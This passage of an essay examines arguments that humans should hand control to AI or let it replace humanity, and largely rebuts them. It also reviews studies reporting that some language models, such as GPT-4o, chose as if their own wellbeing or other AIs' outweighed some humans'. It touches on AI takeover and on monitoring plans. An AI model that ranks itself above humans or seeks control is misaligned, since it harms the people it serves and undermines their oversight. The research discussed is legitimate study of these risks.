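On 25 November, the news site Axios published a story about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the follow-up article in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), the story cited unnamed sources and described a view common inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Yeni Şafak's summary of the original story attributes the view more narrowly to some employees associated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These employees reportedly think that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

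Axios also cited an old Anthropic slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to a Japanese-language summary on HeadTopics, the story cited Amodei's own remarks too. In a February 2026 interview, he spoke favourably about leaving some important decisions about life and safety to AI, and his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* raised the possibility of AI distributing economic resources.

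An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the portrayal, saying that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and said that turning over governance to AI was a terrible idea.

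Rival executives had already objected to handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a New York Times interview on 18 November that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports his warning that control could pass to AI by accident as well as on purpose, and that companies would have to deal with competitive pressure.

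The evidence about Anthropic's staff is thin. The sources are anonymous, an old slide isn't a policy, and employees can hold a view their company rejects. Everyone involved also had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before, and its rivals gain if customers see them as the only companies on the side of humans. The phrase "free will" also confused the issue, since people under a dictatorship still have free will but lack a say in how they are governed.

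### The argument against autocracy

Amodei writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

Amodei's argument applies to an AI that takes power, or that keeps it after people want it to stop ruling. Like Estlund, Amodei grants for the sake of argument that the ruler might judge better, but denies that this would give it a right to rule. The argument applies less neatly to Alexander's AI president, who wins an election and can lose the next one, because an elected leader, human or not, isn't an autocrat. To rule that case out, Amodei would need another premise, perhaps that no election could keep such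 a capable president under control, or that self-determination requires the people in office to be human.

An AI ruler would also differ from an autocrat in that no human would be above any other, provided the AI treated all humans alike and nobody controlled it. This would be an advantage, because part of what people resent about an autocrat is being beneath another person.

Amodei also distinguishes governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He thinks automation is often desirable and will save many lives, but he would limit AI's freedom to build its successors, since AI might then improve faster than people can control. He might also slow some uses to give workers time to adapt. He wants care with safety research done by AI, because people may be unable to trust the results. He expects people will want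 to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better. He thinks other companies automate tasks in much the same way while repeating slogans about human control.

The distinction is sound in clear cases. A hospital that lets a machine read X-rays has not given up deciding whom to treat. But much of a government's work consists of tasks such as assessing benefit claims or drafting regulations, and a ministry could automate all of them one at a time. An official who must review 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without a break, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Ball describes the same danger in business, where each decision to delegate makes sense, but together these decisions may leave people with no effective authority over much of civilisation.

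Self-government depends less on whether delegated work counts as a task than on whether people can still change its purpose, understand enough to know when to do so, and take the work back. A central bank sets interest rates without asking voters, but legislators can rewrite its mandate and replace its governors. An automated ministry could be equally compatible with self-government if its human staff still knew how to run it.

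### After the denial

The argument continued into December. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found that Amodei's post matched the other public statements by Amodei that he knew of. The closest he could find to an exception was the slide, which dates from 2023 and which he doubts had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate, best treated as a rough guess, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei's private beliefs are hard to establish from outside, and they don't affect whether his argument against AI government is sound.

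Mowshowitz is more interested in whether the companies can do what their leaders promise. He reports that Jan Leike, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, also rejects handover. He says the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others, but Barak thinks the present course won't achieve this. As Mowshowitz reads him, Barak's plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz himself knows of only one way to avoid handover that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

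If he is right, people who reject handover have a strong reason to support stopping or slowing the work, and saying that humans should stay in charge isn't enough. A supporter of handover might answer that others will build the machines anyway, so it is better to give control to a good one than to lose it to a bad one. Handing over control could be sensible in a desperate situation, as surrender might have been for the Melians. It would not follow that the machine had a right to human obedience, or that the children of those who gave up control would be wrong to take it back if they could.

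## The argument that AI should replace humanity

Unlike Alexander, successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. They differ about how humans would disappear, and some hope we would fade out gently, but they agree that our extinction need not be a tragedy if something better succeeds us.

### Mind children and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the view in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". As the title suggests, he thought of the machines as our descendants, and he didn't mean the description as a warning.

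Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, in 2025, thinks succession is coming whether we like it or not. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for this in four steps:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
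4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will succeed us. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing beings that are designed rather than replicated. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

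Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, wants people to plan for what he calls a worthy successor. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of such a successor as cleverer, more capable and better at surviving than the whole human race, and "(subsequently)" of greater moral value. Faggella is treating moral value as something that follows from ability, as "subsequently" implies. He doubts that people will have much control over what happens, but hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

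In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk quarrelled over whether AI should replace humanity. According to Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page thought we should let digital minds take over and accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. The word is modelled on "racism" and means treating a being worse merely because of its species. The story comes mainly from Musk, who has repeated it in interviews, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he heard the two men argue at a party. Musk also cites the quarrel to explain why he helped found OpenAI, so he has a reason to tell it in a way that suits him. The public knows Page's reasons only through other people's accounts.

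Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors in New York in September 2025. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Faggella told the audience that humanity is a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and might not be the best one. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed merging humans with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, since AI has learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A library would also preserve human writing, but few people would find much comfort in that if humanity died out.

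Samuel reports that the view is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential. She also points to effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. He wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and the investor Marc Andreessen has called its thinkers his "patron saints". Her evidence shows that successionists have access to powerful people, but it is weaker on how many of those people agree with them, since someone can attend a symposium out of curiosity or praise a movement for wanting faster progress. The former congressman Brad Carson told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

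*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why successionism might appeal to people who build AI. They want to believe that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility that their work is very dangerous. Successionism eases this conflict by treating the outcome they fear as a success. This is a conjecture about motives, and even if it is correct, the argument for succession could still be sound.

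### What the argument requires

The case for giving way to AI can be set out like this:

1. AI will surpass humans in intelligence.
2. Whatever surpasses humans in intelligence has more value than humans do.
3. We ought to bring about as much value as we can.
4. So we ought to give way to AI.

Few successionists would state the argument this bluntly, and Sutton relies more on the claim that succession is inevitable than on adding up value. But without something like steps 2 and 3, the rise of a more intelligent being is no reason for it to replace anyone else.

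The argument also has a gap, because humans and AI might coexist. Suppose AI could spread to a billion stars and produce the same amount of value around each. Leaving our star to humans would then reduce the total by a billionth. A strict maximiser would still object to that loss, but anyone willing to accept even a tiny loss for the sake of the people already here could welcome the AI and keep the humans.

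Sutton's forecast supports step 1 but not the rest, because correctly predicting something, such as an epidemic, is no reason to welcome it. The forecast is also less certain than he makes it sound. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a world government to ban them. Sutton also told Patel that he wants change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because people can agree to something only if they could also refuse it.

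### Intelligence with nobody there

Taylor's reply to Lombardi, that a wider range of capacities doesn't by itself bring greater worth, is one reason to doubt step 2. Another is that AI might be highly intelligent without being conscious. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture while no conscious being notices. He doubts that such a world would contain much of value. He also asks how many of us would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, even if we became superb pianists during them.

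Faggella should share this worry, because the flame in his comparison is consciousness, so a successor that felt nothing would be a torch without a flame, however capable it was. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a machine without experiences could still be a person. If they are right, we might owe such machines fair treatment once they existed, but we wouldn't thereby have a reason to fill the universe with them instead of humans.

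Someone who wants to maximise expected value might replace humanity with AI even without knowing whether the AI is conscious. Suppose an AI future would be worth ten times as much as a human one if the AI were conscious, and nothing if it weren't, and suppose the chance of consciousness is 30 per cent. Replacing humanity now has an expected value of 3, against 1 for keeping it. But if waiting a century would settle the question and reduce the value of the AI future by only 1 per cent, waiting has an expected value of about 3.7, from a 30 per cent chance of getting 9.9 and a 70 per cent chance of keeping the human future. So even someone who accepts the whole argument should hesitate to act on it until we understand consciousness much better. The result would be different if nobody expected the question ever to be settled.

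### People who already exist

Even if AI successors would be conscious and happier than we are, it would not follow that anyone may replace the people alive now. It would be wrong to kill an elderly couple so that a larger, more cheerful family could have their house, even if total happiness rose. A utilitarian can object that such killings would spread fear, but the main objection is surely that they wrong the couple. The family's happiness does not justify that wrong, just as a utility monster's huge gains would not justify sacrificing others to it.

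This objection has less force against a gentle fade-out. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last humans died in comfort at ninety, nobody would have killed anyone. But it is hard to believe everyone would. If only one person in a thousand wanted children, that would be about eight million people, enough to keep the species going. For humanity to die out, somebody would have to stop them from having children, which would not be gentle.

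One can also deny that we should always maximise value. In an essay called *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something somewhat more valuable. Parents don't want to exchange their daughter for a more gifted child, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. Cohen allowed that other considerations could outweigh this reason, and successionists will say that the gain from a galaxy full of blissful minds is enormous. Their opponents can answer that beings who never come into existence don't miss anything. But that answer also seems to leave no reason to care whether there are any humans in a thousand years, and most opponents of successionism care about that very much.

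### Are AIs our children?

Comparing AIs to children makes succession sound natural, because children take over from their parents. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay by David A. Price, whom Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified, but they know that a child has feelings and a life to lose. Nobody yet knows whether an AI does, and calling AIs children doesn't show that they do.

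According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and warned against holding them to an inferior status. That seems right if AIs turn out to be persons. But freeing slaves makes them equals with a right to live among other people, which doesn't entitle them to replace those people.

Successionists' comparison of AIs to humanity's children also fails to justify AIs ending humanity. Children usually outlive their parents because the parents grow old, but humanity has no natural lifespan of that sort. A mother who leaves everything to her son has not agreed that he may hasten her death. When Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". But people who object to being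 killed are not defending their DNA, since a woman may have no sentimental feelings about her genes and still want to see her daughter grow up.

Patel objected that kinship would not be enough anyway, because we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even if they were our descendants. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who controls states or atom bombs, that he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", and that we should avoid feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would want to know what kind of change this would be. Sutton is right that being here first doesn't entitle humans to the galaxy. But killing humans is wrong for reasons that don't depend on who was here first, since it is also wrong to kill a newborn baby.

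Sutton also said that it is our choice whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. If we can choose not to regard them as our offspring, their being our offspring can hardly oblige us to accept them.

Patel drew a more useful lesson from the comparison with children. Good parents try to make their children honest and unwilling to do harm, without planning their careers in detail, and Patel thinks people should aim for something similar with AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but parents teach their children values without needing universal ones.

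### Which side are you on?

Sutton asked his listeners to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe", and Faggella wants people to ask "the cosmic questions". Bernard Williams, the philosopher who described the failed inventor, denied that there is any such point of view. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that people who put humans first need not believe that humans matter most absolutely. Humans matter more to us, which is unsurprising since we are human. He remarks that the variety of insects is as spectacular as anything in evolution, and that we can't make sense of the claim that it is simply better for culture and intelligence to flourish than for insects to. If he is right, we also can't make sense of the claim that it is simply better for an AI to flourish than for us to.

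Critics call a preference for humans a prejudice like racism. Williams replied that people justify the two differently. Racists who had to defend themselves seldom gave race itself as the reason, and instead made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they mistreated. But when we try to rescue people trapped in a burning building, "they're human" is reason enough. Williams admitted that this difference doesn't prove that the preference is not a prejudice.

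Williams ended with a story about aliens who are cleverer and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) discusses the story at length. Williams suspected that people who think that only qualities such as rationality matter, and that being human does not, might end up collaborating with the aliens. He thought the only question left at that point was "Which side are you on?" *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011) quotes this passage. He compared taking the human side to a people's defence of its cultural or ethnic identity.

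An obvious reply to that comparison is that ethnic loyalty has often led to cruelty, and Williams himself mentions the lies and violence that go with it. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* ask which group loyalties are acceptable. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that species is as arbitrary as race. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects that we wouldn't much mind. Grau answers that our everyday idea of a human being isn't the biologist's, so we would go on counting our silicon neighbours as human. Williams's view then doesn't depend on chemistry, though it may also mean that a machine could come to count as human if it lived among us for long enough. Even then, the rest of us would have no reason to let it replace us.

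Whether a loyalty is acceptable seems to depend largely on what people use it to justify. A landlord who lets flats only to members of his own ethnic group wrongs the people he turns away. A small nation wrongs nobody by fighting off a more accomplished one that is trying to exterminate it, and it needn't claim to be the better nation. Resisting replacement by AI is more like the second case. People who face extermination don't even need loyalty to their species, since each can object on her own behalf.

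Loyalty to humanity matters more when nobody would die. Williams also considered aliens who would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, where necessary, some of our cultural peculiarities. According to Grau, Savulescu doesn't seem troubled by this. A similar question arises if humanity voluntarily fades out, which someone who values each person but has no attachment to humanity as such may see no reason to regret.

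Williams also thought that an impartial observer who took on all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu objected that such an observer would take account of happiness as well. Grau defends Williams by suggesting that no sane being could bear so much suffering, whatever pleasures came with it. Singer and Savulescu seem to be right that happiness belongs in the calculation, but Williams's point may be that a being who could do the calculation calmly would be too unlike us to tell us how to live.

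A successionist can avoid this dispute by giving up the point of view of the universe. According to the teaching notes, the judgement that humans are not more important is also made from a human point of view. Someone could say that, as a human, he cares more about intelligence than about people. Grau grants that Williams has no real argument against a person with different values, except to point out that those values have no firmer foundation than loyalty to humans does. So Williams can't show that such a successionist is mistaken, but he can deny that everyone else, most of whom side with humans, is mistaken to do so.

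### A successor in case of extinction

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make a more modest proposal. As Erler describes it, they regard human extinction as a tragedy and want AI successors only as an insurance policy, in case something like a runaway pandemic or climate change destroys us. Under this proposal, humans don't have to give way to AI, and the successors needn't be superior to humans, only better than no successors at all.

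Erler worries that adopting the plan would mean accepting extinction too quickly, and that the effort might be better spent on preventing it. He grants, though, that it could be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case. The plan works least well if AI causes the disaster, because a hostile superintelligence might take the computers the successors needed. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might already be in place and able to fight back. But as Erler says, friendly AI strong enough to protect our successors could presumably have protected us.

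Erler also doubts how much the policy would benefit us. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that successors might carry on our memories, beliefs and plans without being conscious. On some theories of personal identity, we could then survive our extinction as unconscious machines, and that survival might even be good for us if knowledge or achievement is valuable without experience. Erler finds these assumptions unpersuasive. He thinks the case for the policy would be much stronger if the successors were conscious, but that we would first have to learn how to make a machine conscious and how to tell whether we had succeeded.

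### Replacement by posthumans

If people could move their minds into machines, humanity might disappear without anyone dying. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word "successionism" draws attention away from people who hope for something like this. Strictly, the term covers only those who would let separate AI systems displace us. Torres claims that many people in Silicon Valley reject that idea but want posthumans, meaning radically transformed versions of themselves, to take over from our biological species.

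Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, in which posthumans and ordinary humans would live side by side, from a replacement view, in which ordinary humans would die out. Torres thinks supporters of coexistence are fooling themselves, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes competitive pressure on firms whose human managers only slow them down. This pressure would presumably favour enhanced people as well.

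Torres's examples include Sam Altman, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". These remarks show an interest in radical enhancement, but neither man says in them that ordinary humans should die out. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so publicly. Torres still calls such people pro-extinctionists, which confuses wanting extinction with having plans that might lead to it.

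Torres may still be right about where the plans would lead, though this is less obvious than the article suggests. The first posthumans would have unenhanced parents and friends, and would probably want to protect them. We can be less confident about posthumans born two centuries later, who might know ordinary humans only as people living on land they could use. Anyone who wants enhancement without replacement would have to explain what would protect the people who declined enhancement, since posthumans' fondness for them would not be much of a guarantee.

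## The risks of ranking future AI above humans

Calling future AI superior to humans could do harm before any such AI exists, because people may act on the ranking now. It could do more harm later if developers built the ranking into powerful systems, or if those systems learned it from human writing.

### A rule that also ranks people

The argument that AI will matter more than humans because it will be more intelligent also implies that some people matter more than others. If the weight of a being's interests is its score on some test of ability divided by 100, an AI that scores 1,000 has a weight of 10. Two people who score 130 and 70 have weights of 1.3 and 0.7, so one counts for nearly twice as much as the other. Eugenicists reached similar conclusions about people without reference to AI.

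There is some evidence that people who approve of one ranking tend to approve of others. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure "social dominance orientation", a general preference for some groups to stand above others. In 2014 Kristof Dhont and colleagues reported that people more prejudiced against ethnic minorities tended to approve more of exploiting animals, and that social dominance orientation largely accounted for the connection. In 2019 Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber reported that people who ranked humans further above animals tended to score higher on measures of racism, sexism and social dominance orientation.

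These findings are correlations, and neither team asked about AI. People who rank humans against animals usually put their own group at the top, whereas someone who ranks AI above humans puts their own group lower. The studies make it plausible that people who accept one such ranking tend to accept others, but they don't show that admiring AI makes anyone despise less gifted people.

The best reply is Agar's idea that a higher status might begin only far above the human range, which would leave humans equal to one another. Even if someone found a reason to put the threshold there, that equality would be fragile. If some people crossed the threshold by joining their minds to machines, the ranking would again divide humans, perhaps by who could afford the operation.

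### Humans in the place of animals

People often justify how they treat animals by pointing to the animals' lesser minds. A powerful AI that accepted this reasoning could use it to justify treating us the same way. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold in its dealings with humanity. One is that a species with less sentience gets fewer rights and resources, so the AI would put its own needs before ours. Van Belle calls this gradualism, or speciesism, and has high confidence in it.

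Some of the other principles are more comforting. Under "recurprocity", the AI treats humans well because it hopes its own more advanced successor will treat it well in turn. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle too, but low confidence that more sentient beings have better morals. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the list and that his confidence levels are subjective, so the list is better read as possibilities than as a forecast.

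Recurprocity, the idea that an AI would treat humans kindly so that its own successor would treat it kindly, looks like weak protection. The AI's kindness would help it only if the successor learned of it and cared. Humans already face some chance of meeting or building a being that greatly surpasses them, and very few have stopped eating meat for that reason.

A low rank doesn't by itself permit cruelty, though. Suppose a pig's interests count for a tenth as much as a person's. If a pig on a crowded farm suffers 100 units of pain, that counts as 10, which is far more than the one or two units of extra pleasure someone might get from eating pork instead of beans. A consistent believer in the graded view would have to condemn a good deal of farming. Pigs suffer largely because people with complete power over them ignore interests that count even under this view.

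An AI can be dangerous without ranking beings by intelligence. One whose only goal was to make paperclips would use our atoms without any theory about our moral status. The risk from the ranking itself is narrower, because it applies only to an AI that cares about acting rightly but has learned that more intelligent beings are entitled to use less intelligent ones. Developers could succeed in making an AI care about ethics and still produce one that believes this.

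Language models could learn such a principle from what people write. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) reports that the texts used to train these models reinforce the high value people place on "higher" mental capacities and tend to deny that animals have minds. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT models did not reject speciesist practices, though instructions to avoid speciesism helped somewhat.

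*Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did not judge speciesist statements morally wrong and often treated them as acceptable. On a standard psychological questionnaire, however, most models scored below the average human, which indicates slightly weaker speciesist attitudes. When asked to continue speciesist statements, models often complied when the statements were about pigs, cows and chickens but almost always refused when they were about cats, dogs or dolphins.

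These tests measure what models write about animals, not how they would treat humans if humans were the less intelligent species. A model that favours humans because they are human would keep favouring them however intelligent it became, but one that favours them for their intelligence might stop once it surpassed them. The models write differently about farm animals and pets, which suggests that they do neither. Pigs are, by most accounts, about as intelligent as dogs, so the models have probably copied human custom.

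### How models choose between humans and AI

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested more directly how models value humans and AI. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the order reversed, then assigned each outcome a utility, a number chosen so that the differences between utilities best predicted the model's answers. The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities fitted its choices.

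To compare lives or wellbeing, they asked about different quantities and fitted a curve for each kind of good. The utility of *N* units of a good is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants for that good. One unit of good 1 is then worth the same as *N* units of good 2 when

*N* = e<sup>(*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*₂</sup>.

By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. They also implied that GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's, and that other AIs' wellbeing was worth more than that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues, who measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, described the pattern as selfish.

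The formula can turn modest differences in utility into large exchange rates. If *a*₂ is 0.5 and the two *b* values differ by 1.15, the rate is about 10 to 1. If they differ by 2.3, it is about 100 to 1. The method also relies on a model's stated preferences when its answers have no consequences. In a separate test with questions that allowed a free reply, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the utilities predict more than single-letter answers, though the choices in this test were still hypothetical.

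Two later papers tested the method on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied it to seven models' preferences among religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. The consistency therefore seems real, at least when the questions are asked in one way. The paper's subtitle, "A Utility-Behavior Gap in Large Language Models", indicates that consistent answers may not carry over into how a model acts.

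In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes from a set of 50, either in a bare question or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. Each model made 122,500 choices. The models ranked the outcomes in much the same order in each context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

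Trhlik and colleagues did not retest GPT-4o or its exchange rate between its own wellbeing and an American's, so they haven't refuted that result. But they give a strong reason not to treat any such rate as a fixed fact about a model, because a rate found in one context, whether alarming or reassuring, may disappear in another.

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cast 12 models as androids and gave them dilemmas about humans and other androids. Each model sacrificed an android to save a human in at least 94 per cent of 118 trials. But when the models had to shoot another android to get information needed for human safety, seven of the 12 refused more often than not. GPT-4o mini always refused and GPT-4.1 mini never did.

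Li and colleagues conclude that the models drop the principle of putting humans first, and that their moral reasoning depends more on context than on principle. Another explanation is that many people think it is worse to kill someone as a means of getting something than to sacrifice them in a rescue, and a model that had learned this distinction from human writing might refuse to shoot even if it did not value androids above humans. The scenario also comes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game that encourages players to see androids as persons. Li and colleagues found that nine of the 12 models made significantly different choices in a scene from the game than in a matching plain-text dilemma.

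These experiments give no good evidence that current models follow a general principle that AI ranks above humans. But they show that some models sometimes choose as if it did, which is a good reason to test systems in the settings where people will use them.

### Deferring where one should judge

Following a better judge is often sensible, as it was for the patient whose medical system was right more often than she was. But people who believe a system is superior in general may also follow it on matters where they have no good reason to trust it. Participants in Myers and Everett's experiments made this kind of mistake when they credited a system with better morals because it had found a promising vaccine.

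A wrong suggestion from an AI system can mislead even trained professionals who examine the evidence themselves. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82 to 46 per cent.

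A system can be better than a person overall but worse in the cases where the person most needs to step in. Suppose it diagnoses 95 per cent of common cases correctly but only 60 per cent of rare ones, while a doctor gets 85 and 80 per cent right. If one case in ten is rare, the system is right 91.5 per cent of the time and the doctor 84.5 per cent. If the doctor can recognise the rare cases and decides those herself, together they get 93.5 per cent right. If her hospital tells her only that the system is superior, she may lose those extra 2 percentage points because she won't know when to disagree with it.

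Moral questions are harder, since there may be no later test result to show who was right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can give answers that seem morally appropriate even if it lacks robust moral competence. It also notes that human moral decisions affect the lives of those who make them, which is not true of a language model's. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home will live with the decision. This gives her a reason to understand the choice and not just accept a recommendation, though it doesn't make her judgement more accurate.

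Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to a computer in 1997, is more hopeful about delegation. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* quotes his argument that machines took over manual labour and let us develop our minds, and that intelligent machines will take over menial thinking and free us for curiosity, creativity and beauty. This is persuasive for tasks like adding up invoices, but less so when machines can also do the creative work, or when the thinking we hand over is how we learned to judge. A junior lawyer who never drafts a contract may struggle to spot a bad one later.

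The best reply to the worry about deference is that refusing to defer can also kill people. A doctor who ignores a reliable warning out of pride harms her patient, as does one who follows a bad suggestion. So the remedy is to know what a system is good at and how often it fails, rather than to trust all machines less.

### The people behind the machine

When a bank manager says that a superior system has refused a loan, she doesn't mention the people who bought the system, set the cut-off and profit from the refusals. Customers who believe that a better mind has assessed them may not ask whose interests the system serves. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a conventional chatbot owns no property, supports no family and loses no status when a policy changes, so it might come close to being an impartial adviser. However, the company that trains the chatbot owns property and has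 a lot to lose.

Even the goal of superior AI is partly commercial. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said the money would support building such systems. Outperforming people at work that others will pay for is an ability the system's owner can sell. The definition does not imply that either the system or its owner is wiser than the people the system outperforms.

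People also choose, in part, what a system values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias. A company could instead train a model to match its shareholders' preferences, and its customers might be told only that the system had superior judgement.

A model's preferences can shift economic power without anyone intending it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. A person had written one description and a language model the other. The models had to recommend an item without being told who had written its description. Human research assistants were given similar choices. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model-written description.

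| Items | Writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the study, since only 13 people took part, six for each set of items. The difference for products is large, but the descriptions the models preferred might also have had useful qualities that people missed. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), argues that favouring an item because of how its description is written amounts to treating signs of AI authorship as evidence of the item's "superiority". That interpretation is reasonable for products, where both descriptions were of the same thing, but less secure for papers, because humans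 also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, which may have been better written.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, accepts the original finding that models like model-written text, but finds no sign that each model favours its own. He rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid trials. Five models had both written and judged the descriptions, so he could compare how often a model chose its own text with how often the others chose it. After allowing for differences between writers and between judges, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data would very probably have revealed a preference of 5 points.

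This makes "anti-human bias" a slightly misleading description. Anyone who uses a language model to write an advertisement gains the advantage, and people who can't or won't use one lose out. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access a "gate tax". If two sellers offered the same product and every buyer followed an AI assistant with the preferences in the first row, the seller with the model-written advertisement would make 89 of every 100 sales. Part of that seller's profit might then go to the company that supplied the model. Laurito and colleagues also consider a future in which autonomous AI agents trade mostly with one another and gradually marginalise humans.

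Owners should answer for what an AI system does while they can change it or switch it off, and for having built it if it escapes their control. A critic could say that focusing on owners hides a greater danger, since a system powerful enough to escape them would not be serving them. That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks owners are the only problem.

### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

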